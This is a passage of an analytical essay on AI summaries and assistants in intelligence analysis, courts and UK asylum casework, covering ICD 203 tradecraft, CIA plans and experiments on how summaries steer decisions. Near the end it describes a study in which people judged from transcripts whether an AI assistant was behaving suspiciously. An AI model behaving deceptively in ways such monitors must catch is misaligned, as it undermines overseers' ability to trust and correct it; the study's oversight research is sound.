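A hypothetical example from *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) can illustrate the process. A surveillance team follows a suspected spy. He drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and stops at the side of the road.

The team's observations count as collection, as do intercepted calls and satellite photographs. The analyst then evaluates the sources, asking whether the team could see who was driving and whether the suspect might have wanted them to see this. Next, the analyst considers competing hypotheses: the suspect was trying to lose the team, he was drunk, he didn't know the area, or someone else was driving. A fact that fits all of these equally well does not help the analyst choose between them, however suspicious it looks. Running a red light fits at least the first three.

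The analyst puts the main conclusions, called key judgments, at the front of the report. Many readers will read only these, so their wording matters a great deal.

In 2004, Congress responded to a badly wrong 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes by requiring the US intelligence agencies to adopt proper standards for analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set these out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The version now in force, *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also requires analysis to follow nine standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods.

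One of these standards fixes the vocabulary of probability:

| Probability | Permitted terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely, probable |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain |

Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A key judgment might therefore read: "The suspect probably knew that he was under surveillance. We have low confidence in this judgment because one team observed him on one evening."

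### Standards that presuppose an analyst's view

Software could in principle meet many of the directive's requirements without a person forming any view. It could deliver a report on time, cite its sources, use the permitted terms and set out alternative hypotheses. Four provisions are harder to satisfy that way:

- Analysts must be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning".
- A report should explain the analyst's confidence in the basis for its major judgments.
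- A report must separate the underlying information from "analysts' assumptions and judgments".
- The message that readers receive should be the one the analyst meant to send.

Confidence levels are the clearest case. If an assistant drafts the words "low confidence", an analyst can approve them without weighing the evidence, but then won't know whether they are true.

These provisions assume that the analyst has a view but do not specify when the analyst must form it. An analyst who adopts an assistant's conclusion after reading a persuasive draft could sincerely claim to have meant every word. The directive tells analysts to be alert to the influence of existing judgments. McMahon thinks a fair reader would extend this to other influences, but the directive does not mention AI. A separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, leaves bias in analysis to Directive 203 and its implementing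 guidance.

McMahon, a serving analyst when he wrote, proposes to fill the gap by requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He applies this requirement to assessments and deliberately excludes the large amount of data that software may have processed beforehand. People who think preparation is part of the decision would say that he leaves out much of the problem.

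### The case against a clean line

Suppose an assistant searches 300 surveillance reports on the suspected spy and returns the 12 most relevant. If the analyst asked for signs that the man was evading surveillance, the results may leave out dozens of evenings when he drove home normally. The analyst would then start with a distorted picture, even if every report the assistant returned was genuine.

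Framing also shapes the decision, because a summary that says the man drove "evasively" presents a hypothesis as fact. McMahon would therefore require an AI tool to state what the team saw, quote the record exactly and keep any interpretation separate, with a source to justify it. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusions. These are good rules, and they resemble the Quebec courts' distinction between descriptive and normative selection. But a list of three accurate observations can still mislead if it omits a fourth, such as roadworks that had closed the usual route.

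Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, describes the same process in court in *Invisible Judgments*, an essay for the Thomson Reuters Institute. The essay uses the term "micro-judgments" for small choices such as which filing to read first, how to organise the record, which facts deserve attention and which precedent is closest. None of these choices produces a ruling, but each makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see.

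A law clerk's memo obscures many of the micro-judgments behind a ruling. The clerk reads the record, frames the issues, builds a chronology and selects the authorities, and the clerk's initial thinking "dissolves into the memo". The judge's first reactions then disappear into feedback and further research. Dominguez Braswell could outline how a ruling came about but could not identify every micro-judgment behind it.

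AI tools complete the same steps in seconds and present a polished answer. Dominguez Braswell considers the resulting mixture of human and machine biases far more dangerous than hallucinations. That is plausible, because checking a memo's citations can reveal that a case was invented, but not that the memo addresses the wrong question.

This argument weakens the courts' approach most, because that approach depends on separating support from judgment. It also weakens the auditors' approach, because framing is so hard to check. It weakens the medical approach least, because an organisation that can measure the final result does not need to know where support ended and judgment began. When researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial counted the cancers that radiologists found with AI support, their figures already included whatever influence the AI's marks had on those radiologists.

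Intelligence agencies can seldom measure results so directly. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed and easily read output can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. An agency could therefore lose some of its ability to analyse long before a failure made anyone look for the cause.

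### The CIA's plan

The CIA is nevertheless bringing AI into every part of this work. Its OSIRIS platform already summarises large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. On 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that it would build AI "coworkers" into its analysis platforms. He said the technology "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. It will help them draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. It will also sort incoming material and flag trends for them to examine.

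Ellis expects this within about two years. He said that within a decade, officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". He also stressed that people will keep making the important decisions, as The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports.

He also disclosed that AI had generated an intelligence report for the first time in the agency's history. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, another version of the Government Executive article, places this in 2025 and says only that the CIA used AI to generate the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and says no human was involved. None of the three articles says what the report was about, who chose its sources or whether anyone reviewed it. Those details matter more than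 who wrote the sentences. An automatic digest of foreign news would be a modest step, but an unreviewed forecast of another government's plans would already contradict the promise that AI will not do the thinking.

That promise is also hard to reconcile with help in drafting key judgments. The choice between "likely" and "roughly even chance" is most of the content of a key judgment. If the assistant proposes "likely", the analyst starts from a probability of 55–80% and needs a reason to change it. Having the assistant compare a finished draft with tradecraft standards is much safer, provided the analyst has already reached a conclusion. The assistant can then point out that the draft omits an alternative hypothesis or mixes likelihood with confidence.

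The CIA accepts some risk in adopting AI so that it can keep up. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes its director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the agency "can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach". Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence agencies may become obsolete before they notice. Holding back can also make decisions worse. At a University of Virginia conference reported in NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), the researcher Rebecca Hersman said that policymakers frustrated by opaque intelligence may turn to their own AI models for advice. The model would then frame the question without an analyst involved.

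### Pfaff's argument that AI is a co-author

Two months after Ellis's speech, the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a research note by Debora Pfaff that draws the line differently. Pfaff, who teaches at National Intelligence University, argues that generative AI becomes "a co-author of analytic reasoning". The note carries a disclaimer that it is her own argument and not CIA policy.

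Pfaff writes that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data faster, while people continued to debate what the data meant. Generative AI proposes hypotheses, finds patterns and constructs narratives, so it affects how analysts frame a problem before they start to solve it. A human colleague does this too, but AI can influence the reasoning repeatedly, consistently and on a large scale. Under time pressure, analysts shift from making sense of the evidence to choosing between interpretations the system has supplied. Junior analysts may also lose the exchanges with mentors through which they learn to judge.

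Pfaff makes five recommendations:

1. Reports should mark which contributions came from AI and describe the prompts behind them.
2. Agencies should reinforce methods that keep human thinking central, including dissent, devil's advocacy and the analysis of alternatives.
3. Analysts should use several AI models together with human judgment, so that they do not all converge on the same answer.
4. Agencies should train analysts to understand AI's limitations and evaluate its output critically.
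5. Agencies should keep audit logs, validate AI output and review cases in which judgments derived from AI led to mistakes.

The note presents no experiments. It relies mainly on the theory of distributed cognition, associated with the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, which holds that thinking is spread across people, tools and surroundings. It also says that AI cannot think, and reports that a language model, if asked, will answer that it cannot produce new knowledge. A chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence, and the argument doesn't depend on it. A system could shape an analyst's reasoning whether or not the system can reason, and one that reasons better might have more influence.

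A more serious difficulty is that Pfaff considers AI well suited to filtering large datasets for relevant information. Filtering is a form of selection, and selection is where the influence on a decision begins. Pfaff must therefore either accept selection as a job for an ordinary tool, which redraws the line between support and judgment in a different place, or remove filtering from the list of suitable tasks.

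The first recommendation has a related problem. Analysts can mark a paragraph that AI wrote, but may not know which of their own ideas began with an AI suggestion. McMahon expects analysts' ideas and AI's to become increasingly difficult to separate, and points out that analysts may not even know when AI helped produce the findings they start from. Disclosure rules can still help with the parts that people can identify. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* outlines a standard for how American intelligence reports should describe and cite open-source material. The standard also covers AI services.

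The second recommendation needs evidence that each method works. Analysts have used structured techniques to counter bias for decades, but several recent studies of one heavily promoted technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, found that it either did not improve judgments or made them worse. Requiring more of these techniques could add work without restoring independence.

### Whether the argument proves too much

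Human assistants also select, frame and condense information. If that makes them part of the decision, then judges have shared their decisions with clerks for generations, and presidents have shared theirs with intelligence analysts. Few people conclude that judges must read every filing unaided or that governments must abolish their intelligence services. An argument that ruled out all such help would be too broad to be useful in deciding what to delegate to AI.

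Dominguez Braswell does not draw that conclusion. The judge thinks some work should stay with people, but that AI may eventually do some of the more computational parts better. The judge's main concern is whether anyone can see the consequential choices. Congress reacted similarly to the Iraq estimate. Policymakers could still rely on analysts, but Congress required standards under which analysts now have to disclose sources, assumptions and alternatives.

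Anyone who wants stricter rules for AI than for clerks therefore needs to identify a difference between them. One possible difference is that thousands of analysts may use the same model, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose three agencies separately study whether a country is preparing an attack, and each has a 10% chance of missing the one important warning sign in a long file. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in only 0.1% of cases.

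Now suppose that they all read the same AI summary. It omits the sign 5% of the time, and then nobody finds it. When the summary includes it, each agency overlooks it only 2% of the time. If s is the chance that the summary omits the sign, q the chance that an agency overlooks a sign the summary includes, and n the number of agencies, then

chance that one agency misses it = s + (1 − s)q

chance that all of them miss it = s + (1 − s)qⁿ

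| | No shared summary | Shared AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| One agency misses the sign | 10% | 6.9% |
| All three miss it | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Each agency has become more accurate, but the chance that nobody warns the government has risen fiftyfold. An agency that tested the summary only on its own analysts would detect the improvement but not the increased risk.

The invented figures exaggerate the contrast, because human errors are not independent either. Analysts read the same sources, attend the same courses and hear the same rumours, and the American agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons together without using generative AI. How much worse a shared model makes the problem depends on how much analysts' errors already overlap.

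Shared framing would also undermine an existing safeguard, Directive 203's requirement that agencies tell their readers about significant differences between their judgments. If one model has framed the question for all of them, there may be no difference to report, and readers may mistake the agreement for confirmation. Pfaff recommends using several models, which could help. The CIA already wants several suppliers, but Ellis's reason was to stop any one company from constraining its operations. Buying different models will not make analysis more varied if everyone working on a question uses the same one, or if similar training data has given the models similar tendencies.

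Another possible difference is that an analyst can ask a colleague about what they left out. At the Virginia conference, Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame, said that no AI system in the public or private sector could yet explain its decisions and reasoning, and that confidence in its conclusions depends on such explanations. That is one panellist's opinion, and it overstates the difference between people and AI, since Dominguez Braswell cannot fully reconstruct a ruling either. Still, a colleague who ignored the roadworks may remember reading about them and why they seemed unimportant. An analyst also learns over years of working with a colleague what that person tends to overlook.

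Unlike a clerk, who cannot forget a file and read it afresh, a model can be given the same file again with the question reversed, or with the roadworks moved to the first page. An analyst can then see whether the summary changes. Such tests can show how the wording or order of the material affects the model's choices, even if the model's own explanation of them is unreliable.

AI may also preserve reasoning that people usually discard. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that finished reports leave out rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources. It proposes that analysts use AI to record each step, so that readers can search and audit the analysis itself. This would help a reviewer check whether anyone considered the roadworks. But the log would contain only what the system recorded, and a busy reader might ask another AI to summarise it.

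Dominguez Braswell would use AI to question judges. Before offering anything, the system would ask the judge to frame the issue, then show that framing beside the parties' framings. It would record the judge's tentative view after a first reading and show it again later, and it would flag facts the judge had assumed without support in the record. Dominguez Braswell already tries this with standing instructions and prompts, and finds that they work imperfectly and inconsistently.

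The essay acknowledges that a badly designed prompt could harden a first instinct, and that the system would hold a sensitive record of the judge's private deliberations. Its questions would also be micro-judgments, because it has to choose where to interrupt. AI built this way would still influence the decision, but the judge would have a better chance of noticing that influence.

### Which parts are empirical

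Summarising and filtering necessarily involve choices about what is relevant. Experiments on summaries and search results are needed to test whether those choices change what people decide, and whether an AI's choices affect decisions more than a clerk's would.

Detecting correlated error requires a different kind of experiment, because average accuracy will not reveal it. Researchers could give 60 analysts the same file. Twenty would share one model's summary, another 20 would get summaries from several models, and the rest would get summaries written by different people. The researchers would then compare how often members of each group missed the same fact, as well as how often each person was wrong. They could also test whether writing down a tentative view before seeing the summary helps analysts notice what it omits.

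Agencies could also use the directive's vocabulary to test the CIA's plan. Events that analysts call "likely" should happen 55–80% of the time, so an agency could compare how often they happen in forecasts whose key judgments began as AI drafts and in forecasts that analysts drafted alone. For a fair comparison, the agency would have to assign the questions at random, since analysts might otherwise keep the hard ones for themselves. The comparison also could not test judgments that later events never confirm or refute, such as whether the suspected spy knew that anyone was following him.

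## Whether summaries and search results steer the decision

The courts' distinction between support and judgment holds only if summaries don't change decisions. If they do, whoever writes them does part of the judging, as Pfaff and Dominguez Braswell argue. The change may be an improvement. For example, a summary that reminds a tired caseworker of the disabled brakes in the human rights lawyer's claim could prevent a wrongful refusal. But a summary could also omit or misdescribe a decisive fact without the caseworker knowing.

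### The Home Office pilots

Between May and December 2024, the Home Office piloted the two AI tools that it now uses on asylum claims, as described in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One used a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other was a chat-based search assistant that found and summarised Home Office country notes. In each pilot, some caseworkers had the tool and a comparison group did not.

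| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged in the comparison group | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

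The first tool cut caseworkers' transcript review time by 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Caseworkers said the summary refreshed their memory and showed them what the claim was about. The search tool saved caseworkers about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while they wrote the decision.

Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The remaining summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said the lack of references limited the time they saved. Only 26 people replied to a survey after the first phase. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained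 the right amount of information.

Reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group and upheld similar proportions with and without each tool. They did not attribute any of the failures in the interview pilot to the summaries. The Home Office concluded that neither tool had improved or harmed the quality of decisions.

### What the pilots could have missed

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, mainly because caseworkers in the pilot never saw the summaries that the specialists had found to be flawed. The comparison therefore tested the AI and a team of human checkers together.

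The samples were also small. The Home Office does not give the number of decisions reviewed or the percentages sustained. Even if reviewers had examined all 429 cases logged in the interview pilot, and normally sustained 80% of decisions, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about nine percentage points. A fall from 80% to 72% could easily have looked like chance. Reviewers examined only some of the cases, so the real margin was wider.

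A quality review may also miss the harm that summaries are most likely to cause. If a caseworker refuses the lawyer's claim without considering the brakes, the refusal letter can still be clear, consistent and well argued. A reviewer would need to read the transcript to see what was missing, and the Home Office does not say whether reviewers did.

It also relied on caseworkers' own accounts. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries felt that one had influenced a decision, or could have. Their reason was that the tool did not replace any stage of the process. This assumes that a summary can influence a decision only by replacing a stage, which is the point in dispute. People may also be poor judges of what has influenced them.

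The Home Office acknowledged that it had chosen the participating units because they were available, and that it had too few cases to test for different effects on most groups of applicants. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards.

### The rollout and the missing check

The search tool went into full use in July 2025 and the interview tool in April 2026. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls on the Home Office to suspend both tools.

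In April 2026 a parliamentary question asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister replied in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. Specialists were still testing the search tool, which also had an inbox for reporting errors. The department was setting up similar arrangements for the interview tool, which had gone live on 27 April. Norris did not mention anyone checking each summary before a caseworker saw it.

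If 9% of summaries are flawed (e = 0.09) and caseworkers catch half of the flawed ones (d = 0.5), the auditing formula for remaining errors, e(1 − d), gives 45 uncorrected summaries per 1,000 claims. If caseworkers catch 80%, the number falls to 18.

The true error rate in the pilot was probably above 9%, because specialists also miss some flawed summaries. Suppose the tool writes 1,000 summaries, 100 of them flawed, specialists find 90 of those, and caseworkers notice half of the flawed summaries they receive.

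| Per 1,000 claims | Specialists check first | No specialist check |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries written | 100 | 100 |
| Flawed summaries that reach caseworkers | 10 | 100 |
| Flawed summaries that nobody catches | 5 | 50 |

On these assumptions, ending the specialist check would multiply the uncaught flaws by ten. Most of them would not change the outcome. If one in ten did, there would be one wrong decision per 2,000 claims with the check and one per 200 without it. At the lower rate, there is only about a 15% chance that the 334 cases logged with the interview tool would include even one such decision. The pilot could therefore have found no harm even if the tool would cause some without the check.

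A newer model would probably write fewer flawed summaries than GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. The department could check this by having specialists review a random sample of the summaries now in use, which would take far less time than reviewing them all.

### Tools that index and tools that write

The most detailed legal criticism of the tools is the Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The campaign group commissioned it to help civil society challenge the government's use of AI, through discussion or in court, and published it in March 2026. It is legal advice to a critic of the tools, not a court ruling, and the barristers worked from public information.

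The barristers distinguish tools that index or organise a source from tools that write new text about it. An index might show the caseworker that paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 of a transcript mention torture, and the barristers think such a tool could be invaluable. A summary replaces those paragraphs with the AI's own words and may leave out something crucial. Quebec's courts draw a similar line when they let judges use AI to locate information in specified sources.

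The barristers put both Home Office tools in the second group. They also doubt that the search tool is needed. If the country notes are hard to use, they suggest, the department could rewrite them with better headings, and caseworkers could use an ordinary word search, which cannot invent anything. But a word search for "torture" will miss a passage about soldiers who held a prisoner's head under water, and a language model may find it.

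Interviews with asylum seekers may be especially hard to summarise. The barristers cite research in which language models neglected the middle of long texts, had trouble with ambiguity and subtext, and were less accurate about cultures that are poorly represented in English-language writing. An applicant who is ashamed of what happened in detention may only hint at it, perhaps halfway through a long interview. Much of this research dates from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

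The opinion reaches these conclusions about the law:

- A caseworker who relies on summaries in place of the full record may fail to consider relevant evidence, which can make a decision unlawful.
- Decisions based on inaccurate summaries may contain material errors of fact.
- The Home Office must make adequate enquiries into the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions, and does not appear to have done so.
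- Applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and to see what it produces, so failing to tell them "is likely to be unlawful".

Alsherif and Deen overstate the opinion when they write that it found the tools themselves "likely unlawful". The barristers see no problem under the first point if caseworkers use a summary as an aid and still properly consider all the source material. They also say that, as far as they can tell, caseworkers are not delegating their decisions to the AI.

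Their criticism of the pilots is partly mistaken. They think the Home Office measured quality by whether the two groups reached similar outcomes, but the department describes reviews of decision quality. Their preferred measure is still better, because it would count how often the tools correctly identified the relevant facts and how often they missed them. It would therefore detect an omission even when the decision happened to be right.

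The government answers most of the criticism by saying that caseworkers still have to read everything. The Home Office gave the same reason for not telling applicants about the interview tool, saying it is an additional aid and does not remove the need to review the full transcript. The barristers find this hard to reconcile with the time saved, and ask where the saving comes from if caseworkers carefully read every page to confirm the summary.

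Some of the saving may come from less rereading. A caseworker who interviewed the lawyer in March and writes the decision in June may need only a reminder of her account. But the person who decides a claim is not always the one who conducted the interview. For a caseworker who has never met the lawyer, the summary may be the first account of her claim, and a 32% saving is more likely to come from reading less of the transcript or reading it less carefully. The Home Office could report separate figures for caseworkers who conducted the interview and those who did not. It could also record which parts of a transcript each caseworker opens, as the barristers recommend, although this would not show how carefully anyone read them.

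Even rare errors would affect many people. The barristers cite official figures showing 62,171 cases awaiting an initial decision at the end of September 2025. If five in every 1,000 were decided wrongly, as in the example above, that would be about 310 cases.

### Law students with summaries and highlighting

Experiments can test influence more directly, because researchers control what each person sees. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 students from nine American law schools three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The students answered factual questions about each complaint and rated whether the plaintiff should win. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with an AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither.

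Each summary was a single sentence, for example that the defendant had broken a company's operating agreement by taking out a mortgage and admitting new members without consent. The highlighting shaded words in the complaint according to how much they had influenced the model's summary.

Students without AI took about 22 minutes on average, and those with highlighting alone took about 16, or 30% less. Summaries alone saved no time. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group, and neither form of help noticeably changed the students' views on who should win.

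This is encouraging for people who think summaries can merely support a decision, but the experiment left little room for the summaries to steer anyone. Nielsen and colleagues used only summaries that two lawyers had both judged fit to publish, and the summaries of just 58 of 100 randomly chosen complaints met that standard. Each summary reported what the plaintiff alleged. The students could read the same allegations in the complaint beside it, and they had no time limit. A caseworker with a long transcript, a flawed summary and a backlog works under very different conditions.

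The highlighting result gives some support to the barristers' preference for tools that leave the source text in place. The reason for the time saving is unclear, because students with highlighting did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted. In a parallel study of the same students, highlighting did not shift their reading time towards particular sections. But highlighting also selects passages for the reader, and these researchers did not test what happens when it selects the wrong ones.

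The students took part in early 2022, with an older model than lawyers use now. Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, although ETH Zurich paid for the study and a contract protected the researchers' freedom to publish.

### Search pages and shopping

Summaries have larger effects when they are one-sided. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. Others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

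Summaries about harms and summaries about benefits both moved people's attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but clear effect. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those about benefits had no clear effect on either. A summary at the top of the page affected attitudes more than one in the middle, but position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. People who knew less about an issue were more easily swayed by a summary of its benefits.

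Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of order more directly. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then asked 278 American adults to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each item, participants read the seller's description and rated the product on a five-point scale. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Everyone rated the product again after each step.

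The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by editing a real one from Amazon, so that a camera with "fast" autofocus in one version had "slow" autofocus in the other. The reviews were also either positive or negative, and they contradicted the summary in half of the combinations.

The statistical model implies these average shifts in attitude towards the summary's view:

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
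|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive summary | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

How much the summaries influenced people depended heavily on whether they came before or after the reviews, especially when the summaries were negative. The reviews influenced people about equally in either order. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

The gap between negative and positive summaries may come partly from the rating scale. Someone who rates a product highly after reading the seller's description has more room to lower that rating than to raise it. The researchers adjusted for people's earlier ratings, but in the same way for both kinds of summary, so the adjustment would not fully remove this effect.

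Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had moved their ratings more in 27–28%. Wang and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and a review can be helpful without changing a rating. For example, someone may lower their rating to the minimum after reading a negative summary, then sensibly find the reviews more helpful because they describe the same fault in detail. So the figures don't prove that people misjudged what influenced them, but they are a reason to doubt the Home Office's interviews, in which caseworkers reported no influence at all.

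### From shoppers to professionals

Caseworkers and judges have training, a legal duty to consider the evidence, and far more reason to be careful than someone making a hypothetical choice between dog leashes. They also know their subject. Familiarity partly protected people in the search experiment, so an experienced caseworker may be harder to sway than a member of the public.

Other differences could make professionals more dependent on summaries than the shoppers were. The shoppers had only four short reviews to read, and the researchers showed them to everyone. A caseworker with a 50-page transcript would save much more time by relying on the summary, and can skim the transcript.

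The size of the shopping effect probably won't carry over to asylum interviews. The researchers created positive and negative versions of a summary by reversing nearly every judgment in it, while an AI summary of an asylum interview is more likely to drop a fact or sharpen a phrase. The effect of order seems more likely to carry over, because a caseworker can form a first impression from a summary as a shopper can. If the lawyer's summary opens with her conflicting dates for the second raid, the caseworker may read the whole transcript looking for more contradictions.

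The shopping results also give some support to the English courts' rule that judges must read the documents behind a summary, because people remained open to the reviews after reading the summary. The researchers focused on how far each source moved people, rather than on whether the reviews fully undid the summary's influence. They could test that by comparing the final ratings of people who read the summary first with the ratings the other half gave after reading the reviews but before reading the summary.

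One omission can matter more than many others, as with missed tumours, so counting errors would not show how summaries affect professionals' decisions either. If a summary of a patient's records leaves out ten old blood tests, the treatment may not change, but if it leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor who relies on it could kill the patient. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers could give doctors the same records with an accurate summary, a summary that leaves out one important fact, or no summary, and compare what they prescribe. They could run the same experiment on caseworkers with old asylum claims, and also vary whether the summary or the transcript comes first.

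### Links, reading order and corrections

A summary becomes more like retrieval when it directs readers to the source. The two Home Office tools differed in this during the pilots. Users of the search tool said it gave them sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, although the barristers assumed that neither tool provided references. Users also had to open the full country note before using it in a decision. The interview summaries had no references, so a caseworker who wanted to check a statement had to search the transcript for it.

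Adding page numbers would make false statements much easier to catch, but it would not reveal omissions, because the caseworker would be checking only what the summary includes. A better design would also mark the parts of the transcript that the summary does not draw on. If the summary cited nothing from 12 of the 50 pages, the caseworker could read those pages first and might find the information about the brakes there.

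An index can also mislead by omission, for example if it sends the caseworker to paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 when paragraph 41 describes the worst of the torture. But a caseworker who opens paragraph 34 reads the applicant's own words and can carry on to paragraph 41. An index also contains too little to be mistaken for the whole account, whereas a fluent summary can make readers feel they already know the case.

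Reading order is the easiest thing to change. A caseworker who reads the transcript first is better able to notice what the summary leaves out, and can use the summary to jog their memory or find points they overlooked. The summary can still save time if the caseworker reads the full transcript once, soon after the interview, and relies on it only when returning to the claim weeks later. Reading the transcript first matters most when someone else conducted the interview, which is also when it adds the most time. Software could withhold the summary until the caseworker opened the transcript, but it couldn't ensure that they read the transcript.

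The person a summary is about is often the best able to spot an omission. The lawyer from country B would notice at once that the summary left out the brakes. But the Home Office does not show applicants the summaries of their interviews, although they or their lawyers can obtain the transcript and recording. The barristers contrast this with a judge using AI to summarise extensive correspondence while managing a case, which they think could be very useful, partly because the parties or their lawyers can correct any misunderstanding at a hearing.

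If the Home Office asked applicants for corrections, many would need a translation and legal advice, and decisions would take longer. Some applicants would miss errors because they were ill, frightened or unable to read, so the Home Office should not treat silence as agreement. Others might try to add new claims or soften an inconsistency, so a caseworker would have to compare their corrections with the transcript. That comparison would also give the Home Office a running count of the relevant facts its summaries leave out, which its pilots did not produce.

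## Whether the person in charge catches the assistant's mistakes

Most plans for using AI in high-stakes decisions have a person check its work. Quebec's chief judges tell judges to verify every output, auditors review what they delegate, and the Home Office relies on caseworkers to notice a flawed summary. Under the auditing formula for remaining errors, e(1 − d), such a check reduces errors only in proportion to d, the share of the assistant's errors that people catch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are not always the effective and consistent reviewers these plans need.

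To catch a mistake, a person has to know the relevant facts or be able to find them, and then trust their own view over the assistant's. A caseworker who never read about the disabled brakes cannot notice that the summary omits them. Another caseworker may remember the brakes but assume the assistant had a good reason to leave them out.

### How often people are right when AI is wrong

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often people's judgment is better than an AI's. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and deception. For the deception questions, participants read a transcript and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

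GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They also recruited 420 people online, and three to five of them answered each question. These people could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Smaller groups later answered some of the questions with AI help that the researchers provided.

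The researchers set aside 300 questions that the AI almost always got right. They tuned their methods on 40% of the rest and tested them on the remaining 952. The table compares the AI's answer with the most common human one.

| | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only people right | 85 | 8.9% |
| Neither right | 211 | 22.2% |

The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly and people 49.9%. A routing rule chooses one of the two answers to each question. If both are right or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference. If only the AI is right, choosing the human answer makes the result worse. Routing can therefore improve on the AI only for the 85 questions that people alone got right. A perfect rule would score

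68.9% + 8.9% = 77.8%

and no rule that chooses between these answers could do better.

The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points (about four questions) that could easily be due to chance. It sent only nine of the 85 questions to people, so it must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

The rule relied mainly on the AI's confidence, adjusted to match its past accuracy. Average confidence was 77–81% on questions the AI got right, 65% on those only people got right, and 52% on those nobody got right. Low confidence was therefore a better sign that a question was too hard for everyone than that people could help. Even with the best cut-off, chosen in hindsight, the rule would have scored only 69.5%.

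The AI was wrong on 296 questions, and people were right on 29% of these. Even if someone always knew which answer to believe, d would be only 0.29. But these people answered without seeing the AI's answers. A person who can see the AI's answer and its sources may catch a mistake they would have made themselves, so the 8.9% limit does not apply to every kind of check.

### Showing two answers or splitting the question

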